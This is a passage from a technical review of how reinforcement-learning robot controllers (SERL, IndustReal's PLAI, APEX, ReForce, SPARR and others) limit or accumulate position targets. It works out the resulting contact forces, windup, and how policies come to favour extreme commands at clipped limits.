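The 20 N limit applies to sustained pushing. A hand moving at 0.22 m/s, the top speed a 10 mm clip allows, also produces an impact force when it makes contact. With the contact stiffness of 50,000 N/m and effective mass of 3 kg used earlier, this force peaks at about 86 N from the motion alone, and at up to about 108 N if the controller pushes with its full 20 N throughout the collision. A smaller Δ also lowers the impact peak by reducing the top speed, but the peak remains several times larger than the sustained push.

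The limit also applies only to the net force at the hand. Suppose the gripper holds a plug that has gone 20 mm into a tight socket, and the policy commands a rotation. The script's rotational limit is 0.04 radians (2.3 degrees). At a rotational stiffness of 150 N·m per radian, a plausible value, the controller can twist the plug with 6 N·m. If the socket walls resist this twist at two points 20 mm apart, the forces at those points are 300 N each, in opposite directions, so the net force is zero. The plug would probably slip in the gripper first. Still, an engineer who wants to protect fragile pins has to choose the rotational limit as carefully as the translational one.

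Clipping the hand's error also doesn't limit contact forces elsewhere on the arm to 20 N. If the forearm hits a post and the hand can't reach its target, the controller keeps producing the joint torques that would give 20 N at the hand. For a sideways push 0.6 m from the base axis, that is 12 N·m at the base joint. Against a post 0.2 m from the axis, the same torque produces 60 N, provided the other joints hold still. The controller also adds torques to stabilize the arm's posture, which the clip doesn't limit.

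### What Luo and colleagues tested

Luo and colleagues demonstrate the limiter with two logged movements of a Franka Panda arm, plotted along one axis. Both plots show the commanded target, a smoothed version of it, the clipped target and the hand's position. In the first movement, they commanded the hand to move onto a hard surface and keep going. The policy's target continued into the surface, while the clipped target stayed near the hand. In the second, they commanded a fast movement through free space, which the limiter did not block.

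None of the curves shows force, and the paper does not report how hard the hand pressed on the surface. Multiplying the gap between the clipped target and the hand by the stiffness gives only the force the controller commanded. A force plate under the contact point, or the arm's own force estimate, would have allowed a direct comparison with k_p Δ.

Luo and colleagues trained the robot to insert a component into a circuit board, route a cable into a clip, and move an object between two bins. Each task started from 20 demonstrations, and they report 100 successes in 100 trials for all three. Training took 20 minutes for the circuit board, 31 minutes for the cable and 105 minutes for the bins, where the robot learned one policy to move the object and another to put it back. Researchers at the University of Washington used the package to train their own robot to insert a 3D-printed peg. After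 19 minutes of training, their policy succeeded in 100 of 100 trials.

Luo and colleagues call target limiting "crucial" for reinforcement learning on tasks with a lot of contact, but they base this on practical experience and ran no comparison without it. They did compare their policies with imitation learning from 100 demonstrations. Reinforcement learning succeeded ten times as often on the circuit board, five times as often on the cable and 1.7 times as often on the bins. They tested both kinds of policy under the same conditions, so this comparison shows the benefit of the training method, not of the limiter.

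The results show that the limiter does not prevent a policy from learning delicate insertion. Some protection of this kind is probably necessary, since a single stray action could otherwise cause a force of 100 N. But the experiments cannot rule out that a lower stiffness or smaller actions would have been enough for these three tasks.

### HIL-SERL keeps the limiter, except where the robot has to be fast

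HIL-SERL, the October 2024 successor, adds human corrections during training and takes on harder tasks. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* describes the same impedance controller, with target limiting in the fast loop, for tasks that involve contact. These include mounting memory and a solid-state drive on a computer motherboard, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt over pulleys. The policies reached a 100% success rate on every task in the results table, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though the timing belt took six hours.

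In the memory card task, slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper and the attempt fails, while too little leaves the card short of its slot. The learned policy reached a 100% success rate, against 29% for imitation learning, but it did not have to lock the card in place. To make the task easy to reset, the researchers counted a card as inserted if it was fully in the slot without triggering the lock. They suggest applying an extra downward force afterwards if someone wants the card locked.

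The results table lists training times, success rates and cycle times, but no contact forces. As indirect evidence that training did not damage the delicate parts, the researchers report that the computer booted after the robot had assembled it. The limiter may be only partly responsible, because a person also watched the robot during training and could take over with a 3D mouse whenever the policy led it into a bad state. The person intervened most often at the beginning, when the policy's actions were least reliable.

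In two tasks, whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, the policy directly commands a force and a torque at the hand instead of a position target. The researchers compare this command to a desired acceleration, but the controller applies it through the motors without checking whether the hand accelerates as intended. They found this open-loop control sufficient for both tasks.

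A directly commanded force also bypasses the limiter, because clipping the position error bounds only the spring and damping terms. Any bound has to come from a cap on the command or from the motors' torque limits. The hand's speed can differ too. A constant 20 N, the same force that the clipped spring could exert, would accelerate a 3 kg hand to 0.67 m/s within one policy step if nothing slowed it down. If the hand then hit a surface as stiff as the one above, the impact force would be about 258 N.

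These tasks probably could not work with a tight limit on the position error, because whipping and flipping need more speed than it allows. The robot is also not supposed to press on anything solid while doing them. But in the Jenga task the researchers also left out human corrections, which would have been impractical during such a quick motion, so the policy ran with neither the limiter nor human corrections to counter a stray command.

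### Later systems that adopt or change the method

Other groups have adopted the controller with few changes. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Fruit Harvesting* (2025) uses the SERL controller with a policy running 20 times a second. Each command therefore lasts 50 controller steps instead of 100, which halves both the distance in the free-motion condition and the wait for a correction. The paper claims that the clip ensures safe operation during contact, but the formula does not fully support this because it does not cover impacts. RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka*, a guide to a newer training framework, also builds on the released SERL package for inserting pegs and chargers.

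CRISP brings the method to other robot arms and to the newer version of ROS, and San José Pro and colleagues credit SERL for the clip. They add limits on joint torque and on how fast it may change, and a filter that smooths sudden jumps in the target. However, the documentation usually recommends a softer impedance controller over the stiff, clipped configuration because it behaves better in contact, and they used the ordinary impedance controller when they ran two learned policies on the real arm. High stiffness with a tight clip is best justified for precise work, and a soft spring may still be preferable when a robot spends much of its time touching things.

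*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* clips both the position error and the joint torques, but applies the torque clip only on the real robot. When the researchers also limited torque in simulation, learning suffered because the saturated motors no longer responded consistently to the policy's actions. Aljalbout and colleagues had similar trouble with a rate limiter in their simulator. Because the torque clip can only lower each joint's torque, the real arm may push less than the simulated one did, or in a slightly different direction if only some joints saturate.

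Two other systems use measured force instead of the fixed distance. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) tightens its force limits once the robot detects contact. *Contact Harness* (2026) gives a vision-language model, an AI model that processes images and text, control of a robot arm. An outer loop moves the target towards the commanded pose in small steps and shortens each step according to the currently measured force. The target stops advancing when the force reaches a soft limit, and the robot abandons the movement if the force reaches a hard limit.

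With this approach, nobody has to choose a Δ that suits the stiffness, because the target moves only as far past the surface as it takes to reach the permitted force. But the approach depends on the force reading, so Luo and colleagues' concerns about noise and calibration apply to it. The AI model also sets the soft limit for each phase of the task, low when it searches for a hole and high when it presses a part into place. If it sets the limit too high, the controller will press that hard unless the hard limit stops it.

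## Targets that accumulate against an obstacle: IndustReal and later systems

A SERL policy that pushes against a table twice in a row presses no harder the second time, because each command starts from the hand's current pose. Other systems start each command from the previous target, so when an obstacle blocks the hand, small, slow steps add up and the target is soon far behind the obstacle's surface.

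Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) deliberately designed *IndustReal* so that position targets accumulate against an obstacle. They trained policies in simulation to put pegs into holes and gears onto shafts, then ran them on a real Franka Panda arm, where the peg policy also inserted electrical plugs into receptacles. Sixty times a second, the policy outputs a small increment in position and orientation, and an impedance controller pulls the hand towards the resulting target.

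### Two rules for the same increment

The established way to apply an increment is to add it to the measured pose:

s_d(t+1) = s(t) ⊕ a(t)

Here s(t) is the measured pose, a(t) is the policy's increment and s_d(t+1) is the next target. The symbol ⊕ means ordinary addition for positions and the combination of two turns for orientations. Tang and colleagues replace the measured pose with the last target and call the result a policy-level action integrator, or PLAI:

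s_d(t+1) = s_d(t) ⊕ a(t)

If the first target is the starting pose, repeating this step T times gives

s_d(T) = s(0) ⊕ [a(0) + a(1) + … + a(T−1)].

The target is the starting pose plus every increment since, so the measured pose no longer appears in the formula. The measured pose still affects the target indirectly, because the policy takes it as input when computing each increment. But if the hand stops, the formula itself does not stop the target from moving.

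Aljalbout and colleagues compared 13 action spaces, including both rules, which they call the one-step integrator (measured pose) and the multi-step integrator (previous target). In their version, the target must also stay within the permitted range of the commanded quantity.

Suppose the hand is touching a rigid wall, the controller's stiffness is 1,000 N/m, and the policy commands a 1 mm move towards the wall at every step. Under the measured-pose rule, the target stays 1 mm behind the wall's surface, and the hand presses with 1 N for as long as the policy continues. Under the previous-target rule, the target moves 1 mm deeper at every step. After one second, or 60 steps, it is 60 mm behind the surface and the controller commands 60 N. The target has moved at only 60 mm/s, about a quarter of the ISO standard's reduced speed.

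When the increment is added to the measured pose, limiting its size therefore caps the sustained force at the stiffness times the largest increment. When it is added to the previous target, the limit caps only how fast the force grows, here 60 N per second.

The rules also differ in how a push ends. If the policy outputs zero under the measured-pose rule, the next target is the hand's current position and the spring force disappears. Under the previous-target rule, a zero leaves the target 60 mm behind the wall and the hand keeps pressing with 60 N. To release the force, the policy has to command 60 steps in the opposite direction, which takes another second. Engineers can add PLAI after training, when they move the policy to the real robot. This could cause problems for a policy trained with the measured-pose rule, because a zero output always ended the push during training.

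### Why designers want the target to run ahead

Accumulation corrects the steady error caused by friction and an imperfect model of the arm's weight. With the 4 N load used earlier and a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the hand doesn't move until the target is 4 mm ahead. A trained policy typically commands smaller increments as the hand nears its goal. Under the measured-pose rule, the hand stops short once the increments fall below 4 mm, and it stays there because the policy receives the same pose and repeats the same increment. Under the previous-target rule, increments of 0.5 mm add up to 4 mm after eight steps, and the hand starts moving again.

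Tang and colleagues tested this with a policy that only has to reach a given pose. They trained it in simulation without disturbances, then tested it in simulation with added joint friction or a gravity error of about 1%. With PLAI, the final error stayed at about 2 mm in every condition, consistently lower than with a PID controller, the standard industrial design that adds up past errors to remove a steady offset. In a harder test with random gravity errors of up to 2 m/s², PLAI ended 1.6 mm from the goal and the PID controller 3.5 mm. The measured-pose rule often failed to settle.

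Tang and colleagues ran 20 trials on the real arm for each of three goals, and PLAI again came within about 2 mm. The arm manufacturer's own impedance controller, given the goal directly without a policy, stopped 4.45 mm away. CRISP's ordinary impedance controller left a similar error of 4.73 mm. If the manufacturer's controller used the gain of 1,000 that Tang and colleagues list for the reaching test, presumably in N/m, the uncompensated load was about 4.5 N. PLAI reduces this error by moving the target while keeping the spring soft, whereas CRISP used a stiffer, clipped spring.

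These reaching tests all took place in free space, so they show why a designer would want accumulation but not what force results when something is in the way.

### The link to integral control

The appendix of *IndustReal* explains the resemblance to integral control. With the damping left out, the controller's force is the stiffness k_P times the gap between target and position. Substituting the accumulated target gives

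F = k_P × (sum of all increments + starting position − current position).

A proportional-integral controller, the PID design without its damping term, instead computes

F = k_P × error + k_I × (sum of all errors).

Under the measured-pose rule, the error is the policy's increment, so both formulas add up the same numbers. The sum sets a target position in PLAI and a force in the integral controller. If someone pushes the arm aside, PLAI pulls it back towards the same position. The integral controller's accumulated force still points in its old direction even though the arm has moved, and can itself disturb the arm.

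Against a rigid wall this difference disappears. The hand stops moving, so PLAI's force grows by k_P times each increment, just like an integral term with a gain of k_P. The difference returns if the wall gives way, because PLAI's push fades to zero as the hand reaches the target. This advantage is modest, because with the target 60 mm ahead at 1,000 N/m, the virtual spring stores 1.8 J, four times as much as in the earlier example with a 30 mm error.

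### Windup and the leaky version

Tang and colleagues warn that PLAI can suffer from windup in contact, where the error grows without bound and the dynamics become unstable. Their remedy, Leaky PLAI, first applies the previous-target rule, then measures how far the new target lies from the hand and cuts the gap to a threshold ε:

s_d(t+1) ← s(t) ⊕ min(s_d(t+1) ⊖ s(t), ε)

The symbol ⊖ gives the difference between two poses. As written, the minimum limits only positive differences, so a target far away in the negative direction would pass unchanged. The formula makes sense only if the clamp works in both directions. The name is also a little misleading, because a leaky integrator usually loses a fraction of its accumulated value at every step, while this one only has a maximum.

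Leaky PLAI thus limits the target, but unlike SERL's controller, it overwrites the stored target and so discards the excess. It also clips only at each policy step, 60 times a second rather than 1,000. If something pushes the hand back at 0.25 m/s, the gap between hand and target can grow by about 4 mm between updates, which adds about 4 N at 1,000 N/m.

Tang and colleagues list their part-insertion gains and thresholds without units. If the gains are in newtons per metre and the thresholds in metres, they imply the following limits on the sustained push.

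| Part and direction | Stiffness | Threshold | Largest sustained push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegs, sideways | 1,000 N/m | 50 mm | 50 N |
| Pegs, downwards | 100 N/m | 30 mm | 3 N |
| Connectors, sideways | 1,000 N/m | 40 mm | 40 N |
| Connectors, downwards | 100 N/m | 50 mm | 5 N |
| Gears, all directions | 300 N/m | 50 mm | 15 N |

The sideways limits for pegs and connectors are loose. At the listed step of 0.6 mm, a peg blocked sideways reaches 50 N after 1.4 seconds of full commands, and the policy needs another 1.4 seconds to release the force. A 50 mm threshold can stop a runaway target, but it does little to keep contact gentle. The downward limits look much safer, but they are about as large as the 4.5 N load estimated from the reaching test, so the real downward push could differ greatly from the calculated one.

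The same table lists no threshold for picking parts up and putting them down, where the downward step is 1.5 mm and the stiffness is 1,000 N/m. If the gripper came down on something unexpected and the policy kept commanding full downward steps, the force would grow by 90 N per second until the policy changed its output or the arm's own protection stopped it.

*Local Policies Enable Zero-shot Long-horizon Manipulation* (2024), a later paper that also uses a Panda arm, sets tighter Leaky PLAI thresholds separately for each skill, at 20 to 30 mm horizontally and 3 to 20 mm vertically. Assuming the same units as before, its gain of 1,000 limits the sustained push to 20 to 30 N horizontally and 3 to 20 N vertically.

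Tang and colleagues left out force sensors because they are expensive, noisy and fragile, so they measured no contact forces and the policy receives no force readings. They report that the robot fully inserted the part in 100 of 120 trials and at least partly in 110. The remaining failures came almost entirely from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole. The researchers attribute the slipping to a weak gripper, which is plausible, but a strong sideways push could also make a part slip, and only force data could distinguish the two causes. They also did not compare the leaky version with the plain one, so the evidence for windup in their system is their description, which is credible because it follows directly from the update rule.

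### A speed-limited target with a bounded lead

A newer method for inserting pegs also accumulates its target, although its policy outputs no increments. Liu, Solak and Ajoudani (2026), in *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation*, let the policy place three attractors, points in space that pull on the hand, and set the strength of each and the width of two of them. Together the pulls form a potential field, which works like a landscape in which the hand moves downhill. The controller converts the pull at the hand's current position into a velocity, caps its size at v_max, and adds it to the target:

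x_d(t + Δt) = x_d(t) + Δt × velocity

The software recalculates the velocity 100 times a second, but the policy changes the attractors only every two seconds, which makes windup a serious possibility. The attractors' pull depends on the measured position, so if the peg gets stuck, the pull stays the same and the target keeps moving in the same direction until the policy updates the attractors. At 0.03 m/s, the cap that the researchers set for a rival method, the target would move 60 mm in two seconds, which would produce 48 N at a stiffness of 800 N/m.

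Another constraint, equation 16 in the paper, stops this build-up by keeping the target inside the workspace and within a distance ℓ_max of the measured position, which the researchers call a bounded lead. The spring force then cannot exceed the stiffness times ℓ_max. Because ℓ_max is a straight-line distance, this limit is the same in every direction, whereas SERL with equal limits on each axis allows more force diagonally. The limit excludes the damping force, which here depends partly on the target's velocity, so a blocked hand can press slightly harder. With a damping of 90 newton-seconds per metre and a target speed of 0.03 m/s, the extra force is 2.7 N.

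Liu and colleagues do not state the value of ℓ_max, so a reader cannot convert the bound to newtons. They measured an average peak force of 9.1 N in simulation and 9.3 N in nine insertions on a real Panda arm, all successful, with peaks on the real arm ranging from 2.0 to 15.4 N. These forces are low, but the task was forgiving, with a 20 mm peg and a 23.6 mm hole. Methods that commanded velocities or position steps directly had similar peak forces in simulation, and the researchers did not test their own method without the lead limit. The measurements therefore show that the whole system kept forces low on this task, but not how much the limit contributed.

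*PolicyIK* (2026), on converting hand poses into joint commands, also lists bounds on speed and on the command's lead among its hardware settings.

### A correction layer that can wind up by itself

To improve accuracy, some methods also add accumulation to robots whose policy and controller can't be modified. *APEX* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) inserts a correction layer between the two that shifts the policy's target to compensate for whatever keeps the arm from reaching it. This reduced tracking error by 41.2% in replays of recorded demonstrations. On a real UR5 arm, it raised one policy's success rate at peg insertion from 20% to 35%.

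The layer creates its own smooth target, ā, from the tracking error e, which is the policy's target minus the measured position:

dy/dt = −K₁ (y + e)

dā/dt = −K₂ y

In free space, the arm catches up, e shrinks and ā settles. If a wall holds the arm back and e stays constant, the internal value y settles at −e, and ā moves towards the wall at a constant speed of K₂ × e. If K₂ were 2 per second and e were 10 mm, the layer's target would advance by 20 mm each second, even though the policy's own target stood still. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, this alone would add 20 N per second.

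APEX's equations contain no clamp on ā. Zhao and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded, but they assume that the disturbance on each joint never exceeds a fixed size. A rigid wall violates this assumption because it pushes back as hard as the robot pushes. The layer cannot distinguish a wall from friction, so it responds to both by increasing its command. A lead limit like the one in the potential-field method would probably be easy to add.

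### Finger commands clipped at the joint limits

In robot hands, the same rule acts on joint angles. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *REFORCE*, translate a person's hand movements and fingertip forces into commands for a robot hand with 12 joints. Their policy compares the hand's measured joint angles and fingertip forces with the desired ones, then outputs a change of at most 0.088 radians (5 degrees) for each joint. The system adds this to the previous command and clips the total:

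q_cmd(t+1) = clip(q_cmd(t) + Δq(t), q_min, q_max)

The limits q_min and q_max are the ends of the joint's travel. The formula doesn't tie the command to the measured angle, so when a finger closes on a rigid object, the command can keep moving to the end of the joint's range. With 1 radian of travel left, the command would get there in 12 full updates. If the joint's stiffness is 0.5 N·m per radian and the fingertip is 50 mm from the joint, each full update would add almost 0.9 N at the fingertip, and the force would reach 10 N at the end of the range. Wu and colleagues treat anything above 1 N as too much for a paper cup.

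Adding each increment to the measured position instead of the last command would remove the build-up. *Robot-Aligned 3D Gaussian Splatting for Precise Reaching with Wrist-Camera VLA Policies* (2026) uses an almost identical formula for an arm, with the same two clips, but adds the increment to q_t, which is apparently the measured joint position. *EgoCPT* (2026), which also adds learned corrections to human hand movements, applies each correction only to the current frame of the recording, so an error in one correction does not carry over to the next frame.

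ReForce relies mainly on the policy's learned response to measured force to stop the build-up. If a fingertip presses too hard, the policy should command the joint to open. This can work well, but it is not guaranteed. The policy learns by imitating how far each joint moved from one moment to the next in simulated grasps. A finger that presses steadily on an object hardly moves, so the correct output is close to zero, and small errors in the same direction would add up. The training data include artificial recoveries for fingers that have drifted out of place, but only when the desired force is below 0.1 N. They do not teach the policy to recover from pressing too hard.

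Results on the real hand were mixed. Wu and colleagues tested the learned movements alone, with ReForce, and with admittance control, a hand-designed rule that converts force errors into motion.

| Task and force limit | Method | Trials over the limit | Trials with three or more fingers never in contact | Force-safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper cup, 1 N | Movements alone | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 30% |
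| Paper cup, 1 N | Admittance control | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 60% |
| Paper cup, 1 N | ReForce | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 70% |
| Tongs, 3 N | Movements alone | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Tongs, 3 N | Admittance control | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 90% |
| Tongs, 3 N | ReForce | 4 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 54.5% |

The movements alone never exceeded the force limit, mostly because the fingers often failed to touch the object. ReForce made contact far more reliably on both tasks but exceeded the limit in 6 of 21 trials. Wu and colleagues describe its advantage over admittance control in tracking force as dependent on the task. They do not report how far the force exceeded the limit or test whether accumulation caused the excess, but their results show that force feedback alone did not keep the force within the limit.

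### A learned correction on top of an accumulating policy

*SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026), another system for inserting parts, starts with a base policy trained in simulation using the method of *AutoMate* (2024). A second policy, trained on the real robot, uses camera images to add a correction to each of the base policy's increments. After half an hour of training on the robot, the combined policies succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials on each of ten assembly tasks.

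Both policies' outputs, and their sum, stay between −1 and 1, so the correction cannot make a single step larger than the base policy could. Whether steps accumulate depends on the rule that applies them. Guo and colleagues write that sim-to-real methods use action smoothing and PLAI on the real robot, and they suspect that both slow it down. This appears to include SPARR, but they do not say whether they use the leaky version, and they give no threshold. The impedance law in *AutoMate* multiplies the full gap between target and hand by the stiffness, with no clip. If SPARR uses plain PLAI with that law, the limit on each step only controls how fast the force builds up. At SPARR's 15 actions a second, steps of 1 mm would add 15 N each second at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m.

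The second policy receives force and torque readings, so its correction could in principle stop this. But when the target accumulates, the correction can't always reduce the force. Suppose the base policy pushes against an obstacle with its full output of 1 and the correction is −1. The sum is zero, so the target stays where it is and the hand keeps pressing with the force that has already built up. The correction can reduce the force only when the base policy pushes at less than full output. Under the measured-pose rule, the same −1 would end the push at the next step.

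The correction is trained with a reward of 1 when the hand comes within 3 mm and 5 degrees of its goal, with no penalty for force. Guo and colleagues also add successful attempts to the stored demonstrations if they were faster than the median of the earlier ones. If pressing harder seats a part sooner, this selection would favour it, at least until the part slips or jams. They report success rates and completion times but no forces, so it is unknown whether the correction learned to press harder.

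## Pressing against the edge of the allowed workspace

When an accumulating target reaches the edge of its workspace box, clipping stops it there, and the force on an obstacle stops growing. The policy may still keep the target at that edge indefinitely. In reinforcement learning, clipping discards how far a command overshot the limit, and in many tasks the best-scoring commands are at the limit anyway.

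### Beyond a clip, every command has the same effect

Suppose a policy can move its target by up to 5 mm up or down at each step, and the target is 1 mm above the floor of the allowed workspace. Any command to move down by 1 mm or more puts the target on the floor, because positions below the floor are clipped to it. These commands make up 40% of the permitted range. Once the target is on the floor, the downward half of the range leaves it there.

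Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, work out what clipping does to learning in general. They consider tasks in which the next state and the reward depend only on the clipped action. The value of an action, meaning the total reward that follows it on average, is then flat outside the limits. For an upper limit β,

Q(s, u) = Q(s, β) for every u ≥ β,

where s is the current state, u is the action the policy chose and Q is its value. An action far past the limit is worth exactly as much as one on the limit.

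The policies in their study draw each action from a Gaussian, a bell curve around a mean that the network computes. Training shifts the mean towards actions that led to more reward. If the width of the curve is fixed, the expected shift is proportional to

d/dμ E[Q(s, u)] = E[dQ/du],

which is the average slope of the value over the actions drawn. Past a limit the slope is zero, so only the draws inside the limits pull the mean back. With the mean exactly on the limit, half of the draws fall inside. With the mean one standard deviation past it, 16% do, and at three standard deviations only 0.13% do. A robot that takes 10 steps a second makes 12,000 draws in 20 minutes, and in that last case about 16 of them would land inside the limits.

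A policy in this position can return, but slowly. The usual training method treats an action at 1.2 times the limit and one at 3 times the limit as different choices, although both have the same result, and this adds random movement to the mean. Fujita and Maeda's method instead gives all sampled actions past the limit the same credit, based on the total probability of landing there. They prove that this leaves the average update unchanged and never makes updates noisier. With PPO, a common training algorithm, the method learned significantly better in seven of ten simulated tasks over a million steps. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the result to a more general setting with a stronger guarantee on the noise. Fujita and Maeda did not test whether policies get stuck at a limit. Less noise helps, but because the average update is the same, their method does not strengthen the pull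 away from the limit.

They also point out that a clipped Gaussian can easily learn to choose the ends of the range by moving its mean towards one of them. A distribution confined to the range from the start has to become almost deterministic to do the same. Some algorithms squash the policy's output smoothly into the range instead of clipping it, usually with the tanh function, but the squashing function is nearly flat close to the limits. At a raw output of 3, the tanh command is at 99.5% of its limit and responds to changes in the raw output about 1% as strongly as it does in the middle of the range.

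A penalty can restore the slope that clipping removes. Fujita and Maeda mention penalising the size of actions to keep a policy from drifting too far out of bounds. If the penalty covers only the part of a command beyond the limit, the policy learns to return to the limit and stop there, and the robot presses just as hard as before. A penalty on the size of the whole command also discourages the pressing.

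### Why the best command is often an extreme one

A policy can also stay at a limit because it earns the most reward there. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) studies why trained policies so often choose actions at the ends of their range. A bang-bang controller switches between two extremes.

The explanation comes from optimal control, the mathematics of choosing the best command at each moment. Seyde and colleagues take a system whose motion depends linearly on a command a between −1 and 1. The reward is r(s) for being in state s, minus a cost c(a) for the command. A standard result, Pontryagin's maximum principle, implies that the best command at each moment maximises

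b × a − c(a),

where b measures how much future reward the command's push on the system is worth. If commands cost nothing, this is a straight line in a, and a straight line over an interval is highest at one end. The best command is therefore −1 or 1 unless b happens to be zero. If the cost is the absolute value of a, the best command is zero while b is between −1 and 1, and extreme otherwise. If the cost is the square of a, the best command is b/2 until that reaches the limit, so moderate commands become optimal.

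Many robots get a reward only when they succeed, and the training algorithm discounts later rewards, so finishing sooner earns more. This is close to a minimum-time problem, the classic case in which bang-bang control is optimal. The result carries over to position targets because an impedance controller's force depends linearly on the target. In this simplified setting, a robot rewarded for finishing quickly does best by setting its target as far ahead as the limits allow.

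Seyde and colleagues replaced the Gaussian in four training algorithms with a distribution that can choose only the minimum or maximum for each command. On simulated tasks such as running, walking and balancing a pole, these policies generally performed about as well as the Gaussian ones, which also tended to drift to the extremes during training. In a further test, policies limited to the extremes learned by imitating trained Gaussian policies and did well on every task except a walking humanoid.

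In these simulated experiments, the policies preferred extreme commands, and the limits applied to the commands that drive the simulated bodies. That policies would also favor targets at the edge of a workspace box is an inference, though Aljalbout and colleagues support it by noting that clipping can concentrate targets at the borders. Seyde and colleagues suggest that extreme commands do little harm in their tasks partly because a moving body smooths out sudden changes. A blocked hand does not smooth them out, because its position stays fixed and the spring force follows the target directly.

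Action penalties made the policies gentler but reduced performance on some tasks. Where the reward was rare, the Gaussian policies stopped exploring and learned to keep their commands small, so they never found the reward. On a four-legged running task, the penalties reduced performance as measured by the original reward. A robot that has to press to succeed could fail in the same way, by learning to avoid contact because that reduces the penalty.

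### From an edge to a force

The sustained force grows with the distance from the blocking surface to the edge of the box, so designers usually place the floor of the box at table height. The force then depends on how accurately they know that height.

The table below shows three ordinary errors at two stiffnesses. The lower stiffness is used for the SERL examples, and the higher one is an illustrative value for a rigid, position-controlled industrial arm.

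| Error | Floor of the box below the real surface | Force at 2,000 N/m | Force at 100,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table stands 2 mm higher than calibrated | 2 mm | 4 N | 200 N |
| Table tilts by 0.5 degrees, 300 mm from its centre | 2.6 mm | 5.2 N | 262 N |
| Tool is 10 mm longer than the software assumes | 10 mm | 20 N | 1,000 N |

The last column assumes that nothing else gives way. If the contact point has the stiffness of 50,000 N/m used earlier, the forces in that column drop to a third, so 200 N becomes about 67 N. The soft arm's column barely changes. Position limits that are adequate for a compliant arm can therefore be dangerous on a rigid one, even with the same policy.

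### Discarding the command

Clipping lets training continue, but a policy can stay at the edge of the workspace without consequence. How designers treat the edge affects both what the policy learns and how hard the robot can still press.

One alternative is to discard a forbidden command instead of replacing it. This suits grasping robots that choose their motions by sampling. The software draws many candidate motions, discards those that end outside the space above the bin or break a speed limit, and runs the best of the rest. The training data then contain no forbidden commands, so the policy learns nothing about them, and the filter must stay in place after training. The filter bounds the sustained force as a clipped target does. It covers only what the software models, so an unexpected object inside the permitted space does not trigger it.

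A force sensor at the wrist can help with such objects by stopping the motion on impact. This appears in the training data as an action that was cut short. If the policy commands 50 mm and the hand stops after 20 mm, a command of 30 mm would have ended in the same place, so the flat region appears again, this time at the surface of the object. Unless the designers add a penalty, hitting the object only reduces progress, and the policy may learn to avoid it for that reason alone. The force can still climb until the sensor trips and the robot stops, and on a stiff arm a fraction of a millimetre is enough to add tens of newtons.

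### Checking reach and speed first, force afterwards

In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) built a fail-safe for a stiff arm, the UR3 e-series. Their policy sets both the motion and the gains of a force controller 20 times a second. The force controller adjusts the commanded position 500 times a second according to the measured force, which gives the rigid arm some compliance.

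For each command, the fail-safe first checks whether any set of joint angles reaches the commanded pose, then whether the joints can get there without exceeding their speed limit. If either test fails, the robot ignores the command and stays as it is for that step. Finally, the fail-safe compares the contact force with a limit and ends the episode (one attempt at the task) if the force is too high. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues call the reach and speed tests proactive and the force test reactive, since the force test can act only after a collision.

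When a target pose fails the reach or speed test, the published pseudocode skips the rest of the step, including the force test. If the hand is already pressing too hard and the policy keeps outputting unreachable poses, the robot holds its position and the force test never runs. The robot's built-in emergency stop would still act at more extreme forces, and the code on the real robot may differ from the pseudocode. Running the force test first would prevent it from being skipped.

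The policy also gets a penalty of 10 for a safety violation and a reward of 200 for completing the task. The researchers trained eight versions of the policy to insert a peg in simulation, with and without the penalty, and counted a collision whenever the force exceeded the limit. The versions averaged 121 to 451 collisions per training session with the penalty and 206 to 462 without it.

With the penalty, every version collided less often, by 1% to 53%. (The paper lists differences of up to 115% because it divides by the smaller number.) The policies also learned faster. One reached a reward of 100 after 12,000 steps with the penalty and after about 20,000 without it. This is good evidence that a policy learns more from a stop when the reward penalizes it. Collisions were still common, though. Several versions collided more than 300 times in a session of 50,000 steps, which contains at least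 333 episodes because each lasts at most 150 steps.

On the real arm, the two best versions learned to fit a metal ring onto a bolt with 0.2 mm of clearance, averaging 34 and 45 collisions per 20,000-step training session. When they inserted a peg into a pulley with a slightly flexible centre, the averages fell to 4 and 26, which the researchers attribute to the softer contact. They do not give the force limit in newtons or report how far the force exceeded it in these collisions, so it is unclear how hard the robot pressed. The reward at each step also fell as contact force rose, so training favoured gentle contact even below the limit.

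### Ending the attempt without a reward

Many manipulation robots are trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the simplest way to enforce the allowed workspace, usually a box, is to end the episode with a reward of 0 when the hand leaves it. Designers can set the box by taking the range of hand positions in human demonstrations and adding a margin. They can also exclude regions where the arm would hit something.

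When an attempt ends early at the edge of the workspace, the policy loses any reward it could still have collected, so it should learn to stay away from the edge. This deterrent is weakest at the start of training, when the robot's actions are most random. The robot has rarely succeeded at that stage, so the expected future reward is close to zero everywhere and the policy loses almost nothing when an attempt ends early.

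A negative reward per step can also favor leaving the box. If a task deducts 0.1 points per step to encourage speed, and leaving the box ends the attempt, then leaving with 100 steps remaining saves up to 10 points. A policy that cannot succeed would score highest by leaving as soon as possible. To prevent this, the penalty for leaving has to exceed the points saved.

Like any limit on the robot's measured position, the allowed workspace does not limit the force on an object inside it, so a policy that learns to stay inside may still press hard on it.

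### Eight hours of polishing

*CHEQ-ing the Box* (Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe, 2025) combines limits on position and force for a robot that must stay in contact with its workpiece. A Franka Panda arm moves a polishing tool over a 3D-printed bridge. The paper compares several methods in simulation, where the targets are a contact force of 5 N and a speed of 0.05 m/s. The policy commands a change in the tool's pose as well as the stiffness and damping of the impedance controller.

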